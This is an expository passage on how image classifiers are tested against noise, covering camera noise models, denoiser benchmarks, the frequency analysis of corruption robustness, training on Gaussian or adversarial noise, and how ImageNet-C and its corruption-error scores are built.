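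JPEG compression then divides the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and rounds the strength of each spatial frequency within a block. This removes some of the fine grain and spreads each rounding error across the whole block, so errors at nearby pixels are again related.

Adding Gaussian noise to a finished picture skips all of these steps. A more faithful simulation adds noise to the RAW data and then runs them. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) does this for object detection and segmentation, and *RawVLA* (2026) does so for six robot-control models.

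### Denoisers on real photographs

In Plötz and Roth's benchmark, the older method BM3D beat newer ones on real photographs, which gives some idea of how much these differences matter. Plötz and Roth photographed each scene at the camera's lowest ISO to get a clean reference, then again at n times that ISO with 1/n of the exposure time. The second picture should be as bright as the first but much noisier. They then corrected for small camera movements, changes in the light and errors in the gain.

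Each denoiser ran separately on the RAW data, on RAW data after a transform that makes the noise variance roughly constant, and on the finished picture. The last column below gives scores for finished pictures, so its values are not comparable with those in the other two.

| Denoiser | RAW | RAW with transform | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 46.63 dB | 47.14 dB | 34.61 dB |
| K-SVD | 45.53 dB | 46.86 dB | 36.55 dB |
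| NCSR | 42.86 dB | 47.06 dB | 33.81 dB |
| MLP (neural network) | 42.70 dB | 45.70 dB | 34.14 dB |
| TNRD (trained filters) | 44.98 dB | 45.69 dB | 29.92 dB |

NCSR was 3.8 dB behind BM3D on plain RAW data but only 0.08 dB behind after the transform, so most of its deficit came from wrongly assuming that the noise had constant variance. The two trained methods stayed about 1.4 dB behind. The neural network may have lagged partly because the available versions were trained on noise with σ = 10, 25 and 35 on the 0–255 scale, and the real noise was much weaker. On finished pictures, however, the best method was K-SVD, which is even older than BM3D.

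The average noise in the RAW data was equivalent to σ ≈ 2.74 on the 0–255 scale, while most papers tested denoisers at σ = 10 or more, a habit Plötz and Roth call "mostly a historical artefact". The mismatch is smaller for finished pictures. After conversion, the noisy photographs had a PSNR of 29.98 dB, which corresponds to σ ≈ 8. That is still well below the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which is about 20 on the same scale, and shrinking a photograph to 224 pixels would weaken its noise further. Severity 5, at about 97, is about twelve times as strong as the typical noise in these converted photographs.

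These results are from 2017, and better denoisers have long since replaced all the methods in the table, but the artificial test is still in use. *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used Gaussian noise at σ = 50. It drew 116 registrants and 20 valid entries, and less than 0.03 dB separated the top four. The organisers acknowledge that real noise is a mixture of Gaussian, Poisson and compression errors, but they wanted a standard condition for comparing designs. That is a fair reason for a contest, but the 2017 results are a reason not to assume that a ranking with such small margins would carry over to photographs.

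### What calibration adds

*Learning Camera-Aware Noise Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared several noise models with real RAW noise from five smartphones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The divergence was 0.547 for plain Gaussian noise, 0.010 for Poisson-Gaussian noise, and 0.0016 for a neural network trained to imitate real noise. Letting the variance depend on brightness, as the Poisson-Gaussian model does, thus removed about 98% of the plain Gaussian model's divergence.

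The network's further gain is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues found that the values of a and b supplied with that smartphone dataset were inaccurate. After they measured the values properly, denoisers trained on noise from statistical models did better than those trained on noise from neural networks, the reverse of what earlier papers had reported.

To measure the noise, Bhatt and Kaiser photographed an evenly lit blank board twice at each of many exposures. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other cancels the board and leaves only noise. A plot of the noise variance against brightness is close to a straight line with slope a and intercept b. This method worked well for two Sony cameras but failed for the iPhone because the phone smooths blank surfaces, so they estimated the iPhone's a from textured scenes. They also replaced its b term with noise from dark frames, which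 preserves any patterns in that noise.

To check the result, they ran one pretrained denoiser on real noise and on two synthetic versions, one from the noise profile stored in the camera's files and one from their own calibration. If the synthetic noise were perfect, the denoiser would score the same on it as on real noise. The gaps were:

| Camera | Gap with stored profile | Gap with calibrated model |
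|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 5.33 dB | 1.89 dB |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 3.73 dB | 1.73 dB |
| Sony RX100 IV | 0.36 dB | 0.29 dB |
| Sony A7R III | 1.36 dB | 1.31 dB |

Calibration made a large difference for the phone but very little for the Sonys, whose stored profiles were already good. In Apple's profile, *a* levels off at high ISO settings, although it should keep rising with gain. The resulting SNIC dataset has 6,602 images of 30 scenes and includes both clean low-ISO photographs and copies of them with noise from the calibrated models.

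The denoiser scored higher on synthetic noise than on real noise for all four cameras, so the calibrated noise model may still leave out some feature of real noise. The gap could also come from a slight offset between the two real exposures, which would lower only the real-noise score because a synthetic noisy picture lines up perfectly with its clean original.

### Shot, speckle, salt-and-pepper and uniform noise

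Testers often use simpler formulas that each imitate one kind of damage. In the table, x is the original pixel value, from 0 to 1, and n is a draw from N(0, σ²). The table gives the mean squared change, or energy, before clipping.

| Noise | New value | Mean squared change | Setting that gives 0.01 at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + n | σ² | σ = 0.1 |
| Shot (Poisson) | Poisson(λx)/λ | x/λ | λ = 50 |
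| Speckle | x + x·n | σ²x² | σ = 0.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) | 0 or 1, with probability p/2 each; otherwise x | (p/2)(x² + (1 − x)²) | p = 0.04 |
| Uniform | x + u, with u uniform between −r and r | r²/3 | r ≈ 0.17 |

In the shot-noise formula, λ is the number of photons at full brightness, or 1/a in the camera model. The standard deviation of shot noise grows with the square root of brightness. Speckle, which occurs in radar and ultrasound images, has a standard deviation proportional to brightness. Salt-and-pepper noise imitates faulty pixels or transmission errors, and uniform noise is the usual model of rounding. Testers normally add all of these to finished images, so even shot noise varies incorrectly with brightness unless they undo the gamma correction first.

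Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, a paper on visualising the internal workings of networks, give accuracy under all five kinds. They tested a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.10 | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| Speckle | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| Poisson | 89.5% | 10.0% |
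| Uniform | 93.0% | 76.0% |

Salt-and-pepper noise looks by far the most harmful to the transformer, and it reduces the ResNet to guessing among ten classes. Athreya and Rosen conclude that sudden, high-contrast changes are especially disruptive, noting that the noise affects only 10% of pixels. But the salt-and-pepper noise they test is stronger than the Gaussian noise. At a mid-grey pixel, salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.10 has a mean squared change of 0.025, compared with 0.01 for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. At a black pixel, the values are 0.05 for salt-and-pepper noise and 0.005 for Gaussian noise after clipping. A fair comparison at mid-grey would lower p to 0.04 or raise σ to 0.16.

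Athreya and Rosen do not state the strengths of the speckle, Poisson and uniform noise, so we can't tell whether Poisson noise is harder for the ResNet because of its type or because more of it was added. The test set also has only 200 images, so an accuracy of 91.5% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The transformer's results for Gaussian, Poisson, speckle and uniform noise all fall within that range. Comparing the two models within a row is safer, provided both received the same noise. The transformer did better in every row, but the two models were also trained differently.

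Some recent tests put corruptions on a common scale. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot-control models, grades noise and colour changes by ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖, the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original image. The same noise therefore counts as stronger in a darker image. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 scores 0.2 on a uniform mid-grey image and 0.4 on one half as bright.

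Types of noise with the same energy can differ in difficulty. Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.04 leaves 96% of pixels untouched, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood removes most of the damage, which is not true of Gaussian noise. Matching the energy rules out strength as the explanation, so any remaining difference in accuracy must come from the form of the noise.

### When Gaussian noise is close enough

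If a tester knows a and b, a simple transform turns RAW noise into something close to the standard kind. This is the generalized Anscombe transform, the one in the denoising table above:

T(x) = (2/a) √(ax + (3/8)a² + b)

The slope of this curve is almost exactly one over the noise's standard deviation, so the transformed noise has a variance of about 1 at every brightness. In the earlier example, it is 0.99 for the dark pixel. Errors in a and b move the variance away from 1. If the tester overestimated b by a factor of five, the variance would be about 0.55 at the dark pixel and 0.95 at the bright one.

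Wang, Luo and colleagues estimated a and b from each noisy picture alone and then applied denoisers built for Gaussian noise. With an ordinary fit and one of the two denoisers, 44 of 320 smartphone images were more than 1 dB worse than with no transform. A fit that gives less weight to outliers reduced this to 7. It helped much less in very dark scenes, where 109 of 240 images were still more than 1 dB worse with the other denoiser. Gaussian noise is therefore a good approximation for well-exposed RAW images after a change of scale, but often not in deep shadow.

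A noise model may not need even that much accuracy for testing a classifier. For a linear model, whether noise n causes an error depends on u·n, where u is the unit vector pointing toward the decision boundary. If the noise is independent across pixels and has variance σᵢ² at pixel i, then u·n has variance Σ uᵢ²σᵢ². This sum is close to the average of the σᵢ² as long as the noisier pixels don't tend to have especially large or small weights uᵢ. For the same total energy, it then makes little difference whether the noise is spread evenly or follows the brightness.

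Franceschi and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with 30,000 ImageNet pictures. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with variance proportional to brightness, and kept the total energy the same for every picture. Allowing for constants, their √N rule predicts that noise which changes the label 15% of the time will be between ½√N and 2√N times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Most results fell roughly within that range. For pictures with many white pixels, changing the label took more noise than predicted, probably because white areas are often background, which has little influence on the label. By the same reasoning, noise concentrated on the object should change the label at a lower energy than predicted.

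The argument holds only if the noise is independent between pixels and the boundary is nearly flat. Kim and colleagues extend their findings about filters and pooling to Poisson noise. Even when four independent values have different variances, their average has only a quarter of their mean variance. If each pair of values has a correlation of 0.5, as can happen after demosaicing, the average has 62.5% of the variance. For a network that relies on averaging, correlation between pixels is therefore a more serious departure from the standard test than uneven variance.

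The predicted range is also wide. Its upper end is four times its lower end, while ImageNet-C's σ rises less than fivefold from severity 1 to severity 5. Total energy can indicate roughly how much brightness-dependent noise a model will tolerate, but not the severity level at which it will start to fail.

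## Which weaknesses does Gaussian noise miss?

A model that handles Gaussian noise well can still do badly in fog. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise made their networks better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Grain, texture and sharp edges are high-frequency, and broad shading is low-frequency. Gaussian noise mostly damages fine detail, so testing with it reveals little about how a model handles changes in broad shading.

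### Splitting an image into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as an exact sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a frequency, a direction, a strength and a phase (where its stripes fall).

A row of four pixels can be described with only four patterns. For example, the values 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 form a soft edge from light to dark. A pattern's strength in this row is the sum of each pixel's value times the pattern's value at that pixel, and its energy is the strength squared.

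| Pattern | Frequency | Strength in the row | Energy | Average energy of noise at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (1, 1, 1, 1) | Zero (average brightness) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| ½ (1, 1, −1, −1) | Low | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| ½ (1, −1, −1, 1) | Low, shifted by one pixel | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ½ (1, −1, 1, −1) | High | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Gaussian noise has the same average energy in every pattern. Each pattern has length 1, so the noise changes each pattern's strength by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this row, the noise has as much energy as the finest pattern but only a sixteenth of the energy of the light-to-dark edge.

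Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, while photographs concentrate theirs in the low frequencies, which carry broad patterns. Noise therefore obscures fine detail long before it obscures the layout of a scene. This is why researchers call it a high-frequency corruption, since Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to natural images. An image also has far more high frequencies than low ones. In a 32 × 32 image, the 3 × 3 block of lowest frequencies receives 9/1,024 of the noise energy, or less than 1%.

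Yin and colleagues classify other corruptions by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference. The difference is mostly high-frequency for blur, which removes fine detail, and mostly low-frequency for fog and reduced contrast.

Networks can recognise objects from low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% on pictures with only low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, and reached about 50% on pictures with only high frequencies, in which people could hardly see anything.

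### Heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a model is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j) and build the striped pattern U that contains only that frequency, scaled to length 1.
2. Add the pattern to a test image X, giving X + r·v·U. Here v is a fixed length and r is +1 or −1 at random, and each colour channel gets its own draw.
3. Repeat this for many test images and record the model's error rate.
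4. Colour one cell of a grid according to the error rate, then move on to the next frequency. The lowest frequencies go in the centre of the grid.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 1,000 test images and v = 4, which typically changes each pixel in a 32 × 32 channel by 0.125. They compared three copies of a wide ResNet, one with ordinary training, one trained on Gaussian noise with σ drawn between 0 and 0.1, and one trained on adversarial perturbations. The ImageNet tests compared ResNet-50s trained ordinarily, with Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.4, and with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

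The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with filtered noise. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise was restricted to the 3 × 3 block of lowest frequencies, but did far worse than they did with high-frequency noise.

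The heat maps also showed a weakness largely unrelated to fog. Some single waves with an L2 norm of 24, a typical change of about 0.11 per pixel, cut ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although the pictures remained recognisable. An ordinary ResNet-50 still averaged 45% accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ from 0.08 to 0.38. Gaussian noise spreads its energy over every frequency, so it almost never produces a strong single wave.

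### Better in noise, worse in fog

Yin and colleagues then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the same test set. The accuracies below are averages over five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
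| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by more than five points, but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 in low contrast. Choosing among these four networks by their accuracy in shot noise would select the one that does worst in fog.

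Ford and colleagues found that a network trained with Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1) lost more accuracy as contrast changes became more severe. At the mildest level, it scored 90.5%, four points below an ordinary network. At the strongest, it scored 19.36%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, while the ordinary network scored 85.66% and an adversarially trained one scored 55.29%.

These comparisons show that the networks' sensitivities match their failures, but not that one causes the other. For more direct evidence, Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a filter in front of the network. A filter that kept only low frequencies lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 40.3% and raised it in defocus blur from 50.2% to 58.0%. A filter that removed a thin slice of the lowest frequencies raised accuracy in fog to 64.6% and in low contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered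 it in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

This is a reason to be cautious about the large patches and small inputs that Kim and colleagues recommend for resisting noise, because both may work by low-pass filtering. The filter in this experiment was much cruder than a patch layer, so any harm in fog may be smaller in practice. However, a test with Gaussian noise alone would not detect it.

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C except pixelation, so a network can get better at handling noise without getting worse at handling fog. Yin and colleagues had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because CIFAR-10-C includes both corruptions.

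### Noise with the frequencies of fog

If frequency explained everything, training on low-frequency noise should help in fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with what they call fog noise. They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each frequency on average, and generated random noise with the same strengths:

fog noise = Σ zᵢⱼUᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σᵢⱼ²)

Each σᵢⱼ matches the typical size of fog's change at frequency (i, j). If all the σᵢⱼ were equal, this would be ordinary Gaussian noise. They trained a network on images with fog noise and tested it on the fog corruption in CIFAR-10-C:

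| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network worse at every severity of fog, by 5 points in the lightest and 28 in the heaviest, even though the network had learned to handle the noise. Its heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

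The frequency profile measures how much a corruption changes each wave, but not the direction of the change or how it relates to the picture. Halving the contrast of the row of four pixels gives 0.575, 0.525, 0.375 and 0.325. Reversing each change gives 0.825, 0.675, 0.225 and 0.075, which increases the contrast by half. The two changes have the same energy at every frequency, so the profile does not distinguish fading the edge from strengthening it.

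Fog noise has random signs, so it adds light and dark blotches unrelated to the picture. Fog lightens a scene and fades the objects in it. A network trained to ignore blotches has therefore had no training on faded objects. It may also have learned to ignore faint, broad shading, which is much of what remains visible in fog. That would explain why the training did harm, although the experiment doesn't test this.

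Yin and colleagues suggest a different reason. Most of the energy in a photograph is at low frequencies, so a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, showed that a different kind of low-frequency training does work. They started with a ResNet-18 for 100 ImageNet classes, already trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. Fine-tuning it on pictures with altered contrast made it more accurate on pictures with fog, frost or changed brightness, without reducing its accuracy on clean pictures. Fine-tuning the same network on Gaussian noise and blur raised its error on clean pictures from 11.8% to 13.2%.

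Contrast changes have roughly the same frequency profile as fog and also fade the picture, so this result fits the view that structure matters. It is weaker as evidence of broad transfer, because fog and low contrast look alike. Contrast training also improved performance on some kinds of noise but worsened it on blur, which a simple division into high and low frequencies would not predict.

Saikia and colleagues also averaged the predictions of two networks, one specialised for high frequencies and one for low. This pair did better on ImageNet-C than two identically trained networks, and made fewer errors on clean images (22.7% against 24.0%).

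### The case for training on Gaussian noise

Other researchers got much better results from Gaussian noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on batches in which half the pictures were clean and half had Gaussian noise. They tried nine values of σ. The best value, 0.5, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed accuracy on clean pictures (76.1% to 75.9%).

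ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise and two similar kinds, so some of this gain came from training on the test. But accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the twelve other corruptions. Speckle noise, which is not among the main fifteen, raised accuracy on those twelve to 44.5%. The full breakdown for σ = 0.5 is:

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained at σ = 0.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
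| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | +29 |
| Shot noise | 27% | 59% | +32 |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% | +33 |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | +8 |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | +11 |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | +4 |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | +6 |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | +2 |
| Frost | 38% | 44% | +6 |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | −2 |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 50% | +5 |
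| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | +9 |

The improvement transfers to other corruptions, mostly in the pattern that Yin and colleagues describe. Outside the noise group, the largest gains are in glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all affect fine detail. Accuracy does not improve on fog, brightness or contrast. Frost is an exception, because its changes are mostly low-frequency but accuracy still rose by six points.

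Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of the five σ values that ImageNet-C uses. It did better than the σ = 0.5 network on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but worse on the twelve other corruptions (45.2% against 47.1%). So even among networks trained on Gaussian noise, the one that scored best on that noise was not the most robust.

### Why the loss in fog varies

Studies still disagree about fog and contrast, where earlier ones found large losses and Rusak and colleagues found almost none. File compression explains part of the difference. The published ImageNet-C pictures were saved as JPEGs after being corrupted, which damaged them further. One of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks scored 57% in the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published files.

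Ford and colleagues tested the same two ImageNet networks on fog and contrast both ways:

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG | Noise-trained, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, average | 60.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |
| Contrast, average | 45.2% | 39.0% | 35.9% | 35.8% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

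The noise-trained network loses about six points on average when the corruptions are applied in memory, and almost nothing on the JPEG files. Compression adds fine-grained errors, which the noise-trained network tolerates better, and this roughly cancels its disadvantage in fog. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, so their near-zero losses don't show that their network would do as well in uncompressed fog. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory and found a loss of about ten points in fog on ImageNet.

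The training method also affects robustness. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and added noise to every picture, with σ drawn between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a finished network and left half the pictures clean. With their method on Inception v3, the convolutional network that Ford and colleagues had used, average accuracy on the JPEG files rose by 8.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the earlier method. Accuracy on clean pictures went up slightly instead of down. Training on clean pictures probably helps the network keep using some fine detail.

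They attribute the weak transfer in earlier studies mainly to the choice of σ. That choice seems less important in this comparison, because a fixed σ of 0.4 did almost as well on Inception v3 as 0.5 (49.5% against 50.2%). The dataset may also play a part, since the most extreme losses were on the small images of CIFAR-10.

Adversarially trained models can still do badly on compressed images. On the JPEG files, Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 4.6% in fog and 9.3% in low contrast, while an ordinary one scored 49.1% and 42.8%. In Gaussian noise the two scored almost the same, 35.2% and 35.7%, so a test using only that noise would have missed the weakness.

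### Searching for the worst noise

Some noise with independent pixels is harder for classifiers than Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues searched for such noise with a generator, a small network that turns Gaussian draws into noise with another distribution. The generator processes each pixel separately and doesn't take the image as input, so it can't target particular objects as an adversarial perturbation does. It is trained only to increase the classifier's loss, the measure of error that the classifier is trained to reduce, using noise of a fixed length.

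They then trained the classifier against the generator, which they call adversarial noise training:

min_θ max_φ E[ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ from generator φ and ‖δ‖ = ε

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce the loss L and the generator's parameters φ to increase it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. A fresh generator occasionally replaces the old one to keep the search from getting stuck.

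To compare networks, Rusak and colleagues measured the smallest length (L2 norm) of noise that changed a correct answer, and took the median over the test pictures. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, a length of 39 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.1.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Worst noise found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Gaussian, five values of σ | 130.1 | 24.0 |
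| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Training on five values of σ more than tripled the Gaussian noise that the network could withstand, but raised its tolerance for the worst noise by only about half. Someone who tested only with Gaussian noise would rate it nearly equal to the network trained on adversarial noise, which withstands four times as much of the worst noise. Testing with uniform noise wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the results were almost identical to those for Gaussian noise (39.1 for the ordinary network).

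On ImageNet-C, adversarial noise training reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. Most of that improvement was in the noise group. On the other corruptions, accuracy was 47.7% with adversarial noise and 47.1% with Gaussian noise, and fog stayed at 44%. A second generator, which could make noise correlated over 3 × 3 pixels, raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, probably because its noise looks a little like snow.

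### Newer models

These experiments used convolutional networks trained on labelled pictures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off in *FastDINOv2* by training small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures. Putting Gaussian noise in one random square of each training picture raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy also rose slightly in fog (38.4% to 40.2%) and low contrast (45.8% to 47.8%), but fell by one or two points in defocus and Gaussian blur. As in Rusak and colleagues' experiments, the network still saw plenty of clean detail, which may be why its accuracy didn't fall in fog.

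Training on low-resolution pictures first and full-resolution ones later produced a small trade-off in the other direction, raising accuracy in low contrast from 51.5% to 55.2% and lowering it in Gaussian noise from 32.1% to 29.6%. Combining this schedule with the noise squares raised these accuracies to 56.1% and 57.5%. For a larger transformer trained on all of ImageNet, the combination needed less than half the computation of standard training but did not improve average robustness, with an average error on ImageNet-C of 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for standard training.

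*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning shifts the filters in CLIP's first layer towards low frequencies, so they suppress fine detail before it reaches the rest of the network. This matches what Yin and colleagues inferred from their heat maps, and it makes fog and low contrast obvious corruptions to test in such a model.

Other findings suggest that the original account is too simple. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples mattered most for convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies mattered most for vision transformers. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that large-scale tests have contradicted several explanations that attribute robustness to a network's biases, such as a preference for texture over shape.

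*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) divides the frequency range into four bands instead of two, and finds that much of what earlier studies called high frequency falls in the middle bands. It also finds that the wording of the prompt changes which image frequencies a vision-language model uses. A heat map for such a model would therefore apply only to the prompt used to make it, and a different question about the same picture could give a different map.

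## What do standard suites of corruptions add?

A suite applies many different corruptions to the same photographs, so researchers can see when a network handles noise well but fog badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test ImageNet models. That gives 3.75 million corrupted pictures.

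| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Three of the 15 corruptions are noise, and all three change each pixel independently. Glass blur is arguably a fourth type of noise, because it randomly swaps nearby pixels as well as smoothing them.

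Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how networks handle distortions absent from their training data, in the way that people handle a new photo filter. They therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another. For tuning methods, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

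The same code produces CIFAR-10-C, mostly with milder settings. Both suites date from 2019 and remain standard. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026), for example, tests on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at all five severities.

### How the pictures are made

Each corruption is a short program with one or more settings that change with severity. These are some of the settings for full-sized pictures in YAMLE's copy of the code:

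| Corruption | Setting | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | Photons at full brightness | 60 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Share of values replaced | 3% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | Radius of the blur disc | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Motion blur | Standard deviation along the streak | 3 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Brightness | Amount added | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Share of the contrast kept | 40% | 5% |
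| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 25 | 7 |

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a randomly angled line through it. The weights follow a bell curve, so a bright dot becomes a streak that fades at both ends. YAMLE reimplements this function to avoid a software library, so its streaks may differ slightly from the published ones.

Fog takes more work. The code first draws a random cloud map with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial landscapes:

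1. Start with a few widely spaced points.
2. Give the centre of each square the average of its four corners, plus a random amount.
3. Give the midpoint of each side the average of its four nearest neighbours, plus a random amount.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the random amounts, and repeat until every pixel has a value.

The early rounds create broad banks of fog and the later ones add wisps. The code rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with the picture:

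x′ = (x + c·p) · m/(m + c)

Here p is the density of the fog at a pixel, m is the brightest value in the picture, and c rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. If m = 1 and c = 3, the new value is (x + 3p)/4. Where the density is 0.5, a black pixel becomes 0.375 and a white one 0.625, so a quarter of the original contrast remains. The texture also changes, because the random amounts shrink fourfold in each round at severity 1 but only roughly halve at severity 5. This makes heavy fog more ragged as well as thicker.

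JPEG compression is the simplest to produce. The code saves the picture at a low quality setting and opens it again.

### Corruption error

The scoring starts from error rates. Let E(f, s, c) be the share of pictures that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

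CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Papers usually report it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A second score measures how much a model loses. It subtracts the error on clean pictures first:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

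The relative mCE is the average over corruptions. The following example uses invented numbers for a suite of two corruptions. The numbers are averages over the five severities, which give the same ratios as sums.

| | Clean error | Error in noise | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| New model | 20% | 68% | 39% |
| CE | | 68/80 = 85% | 39/60 = 65% |
| Relative CE | | 48/40 = 120% | 19/20 = 95% |

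The new model has an mCE of 75 and a relative mCE of 107.5. It makes fewer mistakes than the reference model in every condition, but noise raises its error rate by 48 points, compared with 40 for the reference model.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

The real results looked much like this. These are Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
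|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

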